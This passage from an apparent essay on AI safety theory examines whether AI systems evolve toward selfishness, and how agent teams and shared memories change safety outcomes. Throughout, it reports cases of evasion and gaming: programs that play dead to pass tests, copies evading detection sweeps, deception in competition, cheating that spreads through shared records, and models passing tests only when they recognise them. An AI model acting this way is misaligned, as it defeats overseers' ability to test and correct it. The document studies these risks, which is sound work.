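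| What might evolve | How it varies | What passes to successors | Why some variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Developers change the data, training and design | Weights, data and methods | Test results, sales, downloads |
| Agents | Users combine models with different tools and instructions | Copied configurations | Profit, reliability, low cost |
| Prompts | People and models rewrite them | The text itself | Usefulness, or a knack for getting people to share them |
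| Shared memories | Agents add and edit notes | Notes that later agents read and repeat | How often agents find and copy a note |

Selection can be weak even when the conditions for it are met. A company that releases a major model every three months produces only 40 generations in ten years, and its engineers may redesign much of the system each time. A prompt can go through 40 generations in an afternoon, but rewriting it does not change the model's weights.

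Prompts and memories also differ from genes because what an agent learns while working can pass directly to its successors. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this inheritance Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. The survey warns that a false memory planted by an attacker can therefore reach the next generation even if selection does not favour it. In the Price equation, this effect belongs to the term for changes during transmission, not the covariance term.

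### Hendrycks's argument

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favour selfish AIs. By a selfish AI, Hendrycks means one whose behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection acts on anything that meets Lewontin's conditions.
2. AIs will meet them, because there will be many different AIs, new ones will resemble old ones, and some will spread more than others.
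3. Competition between companies and between armies will make this selection intense and weaken safety measures, since those who keep tight limits on their AIs will lose to those who don't.
4. Selection tends to favour selfish traits. For example, a firm is less likely to switch off an AI that it has woven into its daily operations, so AIs that make themselves hard to remove will persist.
5. The processes that produce altruism in nature will not protect people. Kin selection would favour AIs that help each other, and AIs have a reason to return our favours only while we have something to offer.

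Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of the future to them.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the case for AIs evolving to be selfish uses "natural selection" in two senses. The claim that AIs will evolve needs only the minimal definition, which also covers a farmer choosing which cows to breed, while the claim that evolution produces selfishness relies on blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

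The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes a Darwinian space, which places evolving populations along several dimensions. Some populations are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, while others only marginally meet the conditions for it.

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
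| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| What decides reproduction | Survival and mating, without foresight | People's plans and preferences |

Boudry and Friederich think the last row matters most. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. This harsh selection produced the opposite of selfishness. A ruthless market could likewise favour docile AIs if buyers want docility. An AI population is domesticated, in their sense, as long as people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it starts to reproduce without them. They accept that domesticated AIs could still be unsafe, since people also breed fighting dogs and could select AIs for their ability to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs competing with each other would be a grave danger.

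One objection is that an AI might hide its selfish traits from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to hide such traits must already be selfish, so the objection is circular. A Darwinian version of the objection would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

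### Digital evolution

Experiments with self-copying programs show that selection can produce concealment even if the programs did not start out selfish. They also show that such programs quickly begin to exploit each other.

*The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, recounts that the biologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer with about thirty kinds of instruction, in 1990. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes programs that compete for processing time, which serves as their energy, and for memory, which serves as their raw material. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and the system introduced random errors. He set no task, so a program's fitness depended only on how well it survived and copied itself. Shorter programs took less time to copy, and parasites with 45 instructions soon appeared.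 They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Some hosts became resistant, and others evolved to capture the processing time of parasites that tried to use them.

In Avida, a later system, programs receive extra processing time for performing logical operations that the experimenter has chosen. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to study a population in which mutations never made replication faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system ran it in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared dead in the test and were not deleted.

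Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up their replication. A mutant that performed such a task half the time had about a 50% chance of passing, and could then replicate faster than its ancestors. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors in the main environment.

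These programs had no goals, so the charge of circularity does not apply to them. Their tricks required only random variation and a test that differed from the programs' normal conditions. Ofria controlled which mutants could reproduce, as a breeder does, and was still fooled twice. However, the tricks had a great many generations to evolve, and Ofria eventually found a countermeasure.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a similar danger for AIs that design their successors. Each AI's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. Under the model's assumption that the two parts evolve independently, evolution increases both. Replacing human judges with objective criteria would not prevent reward hacking, but it could remove the advantage of deceiving people.

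*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* also predicts that variants which only look safe will do best, because evaluators remove the openly unsafe ones and real safety puts a variant at a disadvantage. As evidence, the survey cites Anthropic's finding that a model which learned to cheat became misaligned in other ways. But that happened while individual models were being trained, so it does not show deceptive variants displacing honest ones over generations.

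### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, the term means AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. They suggest that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution.

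Tierra is one of their examples of an ecosystem. They also think some current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are becoming more like ecosystems. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring, and that seems right. However, some developers have tried to build something closer to an ecosystem. On one online platform, agents issue digital tokens and promote themselves on social media. Its rules allow only AIs to create AIs and require unsuccessful agents to destroy themselves. People still influence the result by trading the tokens and voting on changes to the agents' "DNA".

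Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers have selected for traits, such as milk yield, that do not help an animal escape control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so we can learn little from it about agents that can write code and rent servers.

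Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about what happens when anyone can download and modify a model. Müller and colleagues argue that selection by many users, hobbyists and competitors is more like ecology than selective breeding. Boudry points out that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, and that their varied preferences led the crops to develop in many directions. This variety is a good reason not to expect every AI to evolve towards the same selfish type. But if some users select for addictive chatbots, those chatbots are still harmful, even though the harm comes from what the users want.

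The controls proposed in the PNAS paper include restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. According to *Evolving AI* (2026), the PNAS paper also recommends running evolving systems only in isolation until people have tested and understood the results. According to the research centre's announcement, human control over reproduction must be absolute, because imperfect control selects for systems that escape it.

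Suppose 1% of 10,000 feral copies of an AI system can partly evade detection, and a security sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. That leaves 99 ordinary copies and 50 evasive ones, raising the evasive share from 1% to 34%. If both kinds regrow at the same rate, a second sweep raises it to 96%. The sweeps still reduce the total number of copies. They change the makeup of later generations only if the ability to evade varies among copies and passes to their descendants.

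Boudry accepts this logic and thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, but expects a lasting arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong because developers will inevitably judge complex AIs by their behaviour and can miss rare failures. For example, a fault that appears once in a million tasks has only a 1% chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but would cause about ten failures in ten million uses after release. They also cite studies in which AI models copied themselves without explicit instructions. They think this copying makes an uncontrolled ecosystem possible, though they don't regard it as a result of evolution.

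Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by appearance and behaviour for millennia without knowing anything about genes. But a breeder's mistake affects a few litters at first, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy from the day of release.

Boudry also rejects the claim that current models deceive in the biological sense. A gene for deceptive wing markings spreads if the markings fool predators, whereas fooling people has no effect on a released model's future copies. This describes a single conversation fairly well, but it is less convincing for systems that users keep or abandon based on the systems' answers. A reader of the essay points to an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a serious failure of control, but it would be evidence of evolution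 only if altered copies had gone on to reproduce and compete.

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against a grave threat. Boudry objects that the principle does not account for the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology, as happened with nuclear energy. But he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the practical disagreement is small.

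A third contribution asks how a regulator would recognise the danger. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would assess a whole system, including its tools and memory, for five properties:

- it can create new copies or instances by itself;
- its prompts, memories, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions;
- something changes those parts, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models;
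- rewards, market success or evasion favour some versions over others;
- it can reach outside resources such as browsers, cloud computers or robots.

A coding agent that edits a shared memory could already have every property except the first. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories and model variants, and would forbid such agents from acquiring cloud computing by themselves or deploying themselves without supervision. Their other conditions for release include isolated execution, independent logs of risky actions and shutdown tests. They call for measurable thresholds but don't specify how much variation or inheritance is too much. The lineage records could help with this, because an auditor could use the history of which variants spread to calculate the covariance between a trait and growth, and detect selection before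 its effects became obvious.

### A market for prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created the conditions for evolution among AI agents. Each population had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an agent whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or received feedback, so none could adopt a strategy for the market.

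In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty but each token of output cost 1 unit, so an agent had to keep its answers to 100 tokens. A third group had no payments, and each round rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents replaced two randomly chosen agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
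|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the second market, agents that wrote less saved money, but they also skipped the working they needed to get the answer right. Bad arithmetic therefore spread without anyone selecting for it. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. In the same way, selection for long legs makes wolves heavier if long-legged wolves tend to be heavy. The surviving prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founding agent.

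Accuracy rose in the control group, which had no selection, but the rise was not statistically significant over ten runs. The model may tend to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. If so, part of the improvement in the first market may have come from the rewriting, and selection in the token market overcame this tendency.

The result depends on wrong answers earning full payment, and customers who checked the arithmetic would soon stop paying. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose a task on which they expected accuracy and token use to be linked. Still, their experiment is evidence that domestication protects less than it seems to. People set the criterion and got a trait they had not asked for, much as breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

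### Cultural selection

Ideas, songs and habits, often called memes, can also evolve, because people copy some more than others. Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated memes, which people deliberately keep because they are useful, from selfish ones, such as earworms, which spread whether or not they help anyone. The same distinction applies to text that AI systems pass around. Users copied the instruction to "think step by step" because it improved answers, which makes it a domesticated meme.

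Natural selection could favour notes in an AI system's memory that are good at getting preserved, even if they are false. Suppose agents summarise their shared memory after each project, and an ordinary note has a 50% chance of surviving into the next summary, while a note containing a request to preserve it has a 90% chance. If notes with this request start as 1% of the total and no new notes arrive, they make up more than half after eight summaries. Personas could spread in a similar way if a chatbot encouraged users to post the instructions that produce its persona, or if enough conversations with that persona entered the training data of later models. A persona could also become common because a company promoted it, so to establish selection, researchers would have to show that copies resemble their source and that the persona spread because of its own traits.

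Experiments have documented parts of the process. In Vaid's study of reward hacking, agents cheated far more often after seeing in a shared record that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, so behaviour can spread through such records. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes that added selection. Agents played a repeated game in which they could donate to one another. After each of ten generations, the top half survived, and newcomers wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Under this same selection rule, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o and did not reliably increase among those based on Gemini 1.5. The study had no comparison group in which survival was random, so it could not separate the effect of selection from the models' own tendencies when writing new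 strategies.

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that competed for contracts began to misrepresent their abilities. The study calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common in a population. But as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, each agent improved by reflecting on its results and rewriting its own instructions, so the change came from individual learning under competition. The study is good evidence that competition can encourage deception, but weak evidence about natural selection.

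### Predictions about populations

Theories of single agents explain behaviour by what an agent wants or has learned to do. Evolutionary theory can also predict changes that no agent seeks, such as the fall in accuracy in the token market, which interviews with the agents about their goals would not have revealed. Developers also cannot vouch for a future population by testing a sample of the present one. If one agent in 1,000 has a trait that lets it spread 10% faster per round, a test of 100 agents will miss the trait about 90% of the time, yet the trait will reach half the population in 73 rounds.

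Predicting how AI systems would evolve after release requires knowing which traits vary, whether copies inherit them and what makes them spread. Hendrycks goes too far when he infers selfishness from competition alone, because the token market was also competitive and produced terse, useless calculators. He also treats all AI generations as potentially fast, although only prompts and memories now change that quickly.

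Boudry is too reassuring in arguing that parasites seldom kill off their hosts and that arms races seldom end in permanent victory. There are exceptions, such as a fungus that has driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction. The comparison also assumes that feral AIs would depend on people as parasites depend on hosts. If they needed only computers and electricity, they would be our competitors, and species can drive their competitors to extinction.

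## Can the theories be combined in one safety analysis?

We could combine the theories by finding a single one that describes genes, networks, agents and companies in the same terms. Or we could keep a separate theory for each level and specify where a result from one becomes a premise of another. Frank's law applies at every level, but it only divides a change into parts, so a useful single theory would have to add testable claims.

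### Hierarchical and scale-free agency

Companies are made up of departments, which are made up of people, and it is often useful to treat all three as agents with goals. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks good mathematics for this kind of nesting. Kulveit wants a theory in which a whole is the same type of object as its parts, which rules out a theory of voting that takes agents as input and produces a contract. Kulveit also wants the theory to represent goals and beliefs, and to describe conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining agency at its employees' expense.

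Kulveit hopes for a breakthrough comparable to game theory, one that might even make it possible to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. No such formalism exists yet, so the proposal makes no predictions. A commenter objects that people who study economies or minds combine different tools for different parts and rarely rely on one formula for the whole. Kulveit replies that a mathematical specification of how an AI's values should develop would be more likely to hold up as AIs become more intelligent.

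Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, has a similar aim, a "scale-free" theory that takes the same form for a drive within a mind, a person and an organisation. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, develop a formal version. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which stands for both what it expects and what it favours. To get a group's distribution, they raise each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results, and rescale them to add up to 1:

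*P*(*o*) ∝ *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ.

Like its members, the group is a probability distribution, so it can join a larger group. A member's welfare is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what happens.

Suppose one part of a coding agent favours speed and another favours thoroughness. The first gives 30% to a quick patch, 0.1% to a full rewrite and 69.9% to a small, tested fix. The second swaps the figures for the patch and the rewrite. If the agent combines the two sets of probabilities as a weighted product, with equal weights, it chooses the tested fix 95% of the time, and each part's welfare rises from −0.62 to −0.53. If it averaged the probabilities instead, each part's welfare would fall to −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one member better off without harming another. Multiplying the probabilities of two agents who disagree has the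 same limit when there are only two outcomes.

They also prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses, so what benefits a whole does not always benefit its parts, even in a theory designed to work at every level.

The paper comes closest to a prediction about AI when it discusses the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make an opposite persona easier to bring out. Lee and colleagues prove that if developers strengthen a helpful persona enough while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost the same, and no persona that agrees with it loses weight, then an opposing persona must gain weight. They also prove that, for a given small change to the model, bringing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful one alone.

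These theorems are hard to apply to a real network. Another theorem in the paper shows that any such agent can be split into any number of different parts, so we can't identify a model's personas from its outputs. Lee and colleagues accept this, and present their analysis as a theoretical baseline that does not identify mechanisms in any particular model. The definition of welfare is also questionable, because someone can expect a storm without wanting one.

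### Active inference

Kulveit is also interested in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action as ways to avoid surprise. Its central quantity is the variational free energy,

*F* = E_q[ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*, *s*)] = KL(*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)) − ln *p*(*o*),

where *o* is what the agent observes, *s* is the hidden state of the world, *q* is the agent's beliefs about that state and *p* is its model of how states produce observations. The KL term measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the ones its model and the observation support. The last term is the surprise, which is larger for less probable observations.

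Suppose a coding agent sees a test fail. It had thought there was an 80% chance that the code was at fault, in which case the test would fail half the time, and a 20% chance that the test was wrong and would always fail. The failure had a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the surprise is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. If the agent keeps its old beliefs, *F* is 0.55. If it updates to a 67% chance that the code is at fault, *F* falls to 0.51, the lowest value possible for this observation.

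The agent can reduce its surprise further only by acting to change what it observes. The theory represents goals as expectations. If we model the agent as expecting tests to pass 99% of the time, a failure has a surprise of 4.6, so the agent will try to avoid one. But it could do that by repairing the code or by deleting the test. To predict which it will do, we would have to specify whether its expectations include a preference for honest repairs, and we can't work that out from the formula.

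The theory has had some experimental success. In 2022, researchers connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong and gave them unpredictable stimulation whenever they missed the ball. The neurons got better at hitting it. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, an essay that favours active inference, cites this result as evidence that living systems must minimise surprise. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that neurons can learn to avoid unpredictable input.

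The essay itself raises a problem about levels. A neuron is part of a person, who is part of a family and a company, and current theories do not specify whose surprise the neuron should minimise. The theory may also fail to identify agents. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports a finding by Baltieri and Suzuki that the free energy principle, on which active inference rests, does not meet all of three proposed conditions for agency: that an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is itself a source of its activity, and can succeed or fail by its own standards.

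### Evolution as multilevel learning

In *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021) start from learning instead of agency. They assume that every evolving system has a loss function that falls over time, and that its variables change at very different speeds. In living things, the environment changes fastest, organisms' traits more slowly and genes slowest of all. Information passes from faster levels to slower ones through learning, and information passed back helps the faster levels predict their surroundings. In this scheme, genes correspond to a neural network's weights, and traits to the activity of its neurons.

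From these principles, Vanchurin and colleagues derive a general version of the rule that information flows from DNA to proteins. They also argue that natural selection, genetic parasites and programmed death follow from the principles. Biologists already knew about these, so deriving them is a weaker test of the theory than predicting something new.

*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) makes a more specific claim, which relates the genetic variance of traits to random fluctuations in selection. For example, selection on tail length might fluctuate with four times the variance of selection on leg length. In suitable units, tail length should then have the same genetic variance as leg length if evolution works like ordinary stochastic gradient descent, half as much if it works like Adam, and a quarter as much if it works like natural gradient descent. Biologists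 could find out which is right, but Vanchurin notes that nobody has directly measured the fluctuations.

The first assumption is the main weakness. Vanchurin and colleagues admit that it might look almost trivial when stated so generally. It can also be false, because when success depends on rivals, a population can cycle through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no fixed loss keeps falling. Competition between AI products could well work this way.

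None of these theories yet makes a prediction about a particular coding agent that a narrower theory could not make more simply.

### The coding agent, level by level

The alternative is to choose a theory for each level and say in advance what evidence would count against that choice. The table does this for the coding agent trained on test results and a reward model's score.

| Unit | Criterion | Timescale | Theory | Prediction | Sign that the theory is wrong here |
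|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters' habits of judgement | Approval, saved effort and other rewards | Years, or generations for inherited tendencies | Evolution and lifetime learning | A reward model trained on quick ratings overrates flattery | Careful ratings by experts lead to the same bias |
| Circuits in the network | Reward | Minutes to months | Behavioural selection model | Special code for a faulty test spreads once the agent tries it | The code often earns extra reward but does not spread |
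| Candidate repairs during a task | The agent's own estimate of success | Seconds to hours | Decision theory | The agent chooses differently when its beliefs about the results change | It makes the same repair whatever it believes |
| Versions of the model | Evaluation scores | Days to months | Goodhart's law | The winning version does worse on new tests | Scores hold up on new tests, however many versions competed |
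| A team of agents | A finished project | Hours to days | Game theory and the study of organisations | Results depend on roles and communication | Tests of one agent predict the team's results under any arrangement |
| Notes in a shared memory | Reading and copying by agents | Minutes to weeks | Cultural evolution | Notes that ask agents to preserve them spread | Agents copy a note just as often without the request |
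| Rival products | Continued use | Months to years | Natural selection | Traits that attract users become common through copying | New products owe their traits to redesign, not to successful predecessors |

Some of these predictions are quantitative. Suppose developers compare 20 equally good versions, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner's score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, so it should fall by about that much on a new test. A fall of 15 points would suggest that the winner had learned to exploit the original tests, and the developers would need to look at its training.

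The evidence on candidate repairs is mixed so far. The late version of o3 acted on its beliefs about the grader, as decision theory would predict, but the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained to cheat seemed to rely on a set of tricks.

### Mistaking the training objective for the goal

The formula for the coding agent's reward describes what its training strengthens at the level of circuits. It doesn't establish the agent's goals at the level of plans, so we can't treat it as the agent's utility function and conclude that the agent wants to pass tests and get high scores from the reward model.

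Inferring a network's goal from its training reward is unsafe, as the Sokoban network shows. Its reward fell with every move it made, but it did not represent short paths as a goal. Someone who inferred that goal from the reward would have predicted most of its moves correctly, but would have been wrong when researchers made it take a longer path.

For the coding agent, the mistake could lead developers to choose the wrong remedy. If the agent writes special code for a faulty test because it wants reward, convincing it that such code earns nothing should make it stop. If it writes the code out of habit, it may continue, and the developers will have to train the habit away. They can find out which explanation is right by changing the agent's beliefs about the reward and watching what it does, but not by studying the reward function.

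### Inferring a team's safety from its members'

Developers mostly test models one at a time, but users often run them in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers. Both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

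The instructions were to produce a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14. Each agent or team therefore had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the catch rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. We therefore can't predict how a team of copies of a model will behave from how one copy behaves alone, or from how the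 team behaved on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the five models, the single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams. Among runs that matched on these three behaviours, the difference was only 4 points. Statistically, the behaviours account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the effect was not significant. Neither figure proves that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.

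They did assign the teams' structures, which is better evidence. Giving teams a group chat, having them review each other's work, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program and authority to edit any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points, to slightly above the single agents' level. On the news task, it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

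The study covers only Claude models. Its safety score measures only one side of a trade-off, so a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score. The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the right one, so they have shown only that organising a model as a team can greatly change its decisions, usually making them less safe.

The agents in that study all shared a goal. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user. Across 77 scenarios, the agents had to share a resource such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The paper compared a single coordinator, which served all the users, with teams whose members could message each other. The table gives three of the results for Claude Opus 5.

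| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The causes differed between tasks. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a fourth task, ordering food or booking trips for a group, the team often placed the order before the responsible agent had received a relevant message. When Opus 5 teams that had failed this task tried again, 46% honoured the request. This rose to 73% when the researchers blocked checkout until the responsible agent had read its messages.

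Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured performance, although some requests concerned safety, such as one to eat early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator could also see every user's request, so part of its advantage came from having more information. In the clinic, clear instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's.

Agents can produce a bad result together even if each one's choices look reasonable. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents sending jobs to two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. Suppose each agent chooses the larger service with a probability of 3/4. If they choose independently, they complete about 7.4 jobs on average. If they all base the choice on the same random number, all nine choose the same service and the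 average falls to 5. In the experiment, two models chose each service at nearly the same rate whether the agents shared a number or each had a different one, but the groups did much better with different numbers.

Shared information can have the same effect as a shared random number. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that AI drivers who received the same forecast about other drivers tended to react alike. None of the AI drivers averaged less than 60 minutes, while 129 of 240 people did. We could not find this problem by testing one driver, because the travel time on a road depends on how many others choose it.

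### Where one theory can hand over to another

If we use several theories, we need to know when the result of one can serve as a premise of the next. For example, after analysing individual agents, we might want to treat their team as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as one agent if a simpler model, in which a single agent rationally pursues a goal, correctly predicts what the group does, including after someone changes its members.

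They apply the test to a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" learns to predict reward and an "actor" chooses whatever the critic rates highly. They prove that, in a simple one-step version, the pair behaves as a single agent that maximises reward, even though neither part aims at the reward itself.

They also simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels, then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as an agent. When each country adopted its median vote, the prediction error was 89% lower than if they had assumed that nothing would change. The error was 95% lower under a scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, but 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided. Whether a country behaves like an agent can therefore depend on how it combines its citizens' wishes.

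The test excludes goals that fit any system but predict nothing about it. For example, we could count any system as an agent by supposing that it values all outcomes equally. To apply the test to a team of coding agents, we could propose a goal such as "finish on time", change one agent's instructions, and check whether the goal still predicts what the team produces.

We cannot use some other results in the next theory because they don't have the form it needs. The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns what an outsider can compute from an agent's choices, so we cannot use it as a premise about how the agent plans. The proof by Bell and colleagues covers learners that assign values to actions, and it doesn't apply to a language model trained in another way.

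A handover can also fail because the conditions change. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that were almost equally good at choosing among finished attempts, but this was a poor basis for predicting how well they would work in training.

### Feedback between levels

Theories are easiest to combine when the levels they describe change at very different speeds. We can then treat the slower level as fixed while we analyse the faster one, and use the faster level's average behaviour when we analyse the slower one. Vanchurin and colleagues include this separation of speeds among their principles, arguing that without it the division into large-scale and small-scale levels would not be apparent.

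A coding agent's weights normally stay the same during a task, so we can usually analyse its plans and its training separately. But a shared memory changes while agents are using it. In Vaid's experiment, seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 33% to 94%. Suppose ten such agents work one after another, honest entries have no effect, and every cheat succeeds and appears in the record. On average, 7.6 agents would cheat, compared with 3.3 if we tested them separately, because the first cheat raises the rate for every later agent.

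To analyse this system, we have to model the notes and the agents' choices together. The same is true of the self-driving cars whose careful policy leads other drivers to cut them off. An average that we measure before the other level has reacted may not predict what happens afterwards.

A model that understands its training creates a more serious problem, even if the levels run at very different speeds. Its plans take seconds but can include predictions about weight updates and release decisions that are weeks away. The developers' choices then depend on how the model expects them to choose.

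For example, suppose a badly motivated model does not recognise tests and fails each one 10% of the time, while a well-motivated model always passes. If a model passes 50 independent tests, the odds that it is badly motivated fall by a factor of about 200. But if a badly motivated model recognises every test and behaves well to protect its goals, it will also pass all 50, and the odds will not change. Developers could then not use the test results to infer the model's motives and would need other evidence, such as its internal activity.

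### The case against combining

Each added theory brings assumptions about what counts as a unit, an outcome or a motive, and each handover between theories adds more. If an argument depends on six handovers, each with an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all six are sound is only 53%. Allowing three plausible theories at each of six levels gives 729 combinations, and some will probably fit whatever happens.

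*A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* is more favourable to having many theories. It treats all of them as wrong but most as useful, and recommends applying competing theories to the same design to see what each predicts. Agreement between theories that rest on different assumptions would be reassuring. When theories disagree, we need tests to decide between them, and nobody has yet run those tests for most of the levels in the table.

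A safety analysis sometimes needs a theory of only one level. Srinivasan and colleagues found an effective remedy for their teams of agents by studying how the agents divided responsibility, without explaining how training had produced the agents' habits. A theory of gradient descent would have added assumptions to their analysis and probably would not have improved the remedy.

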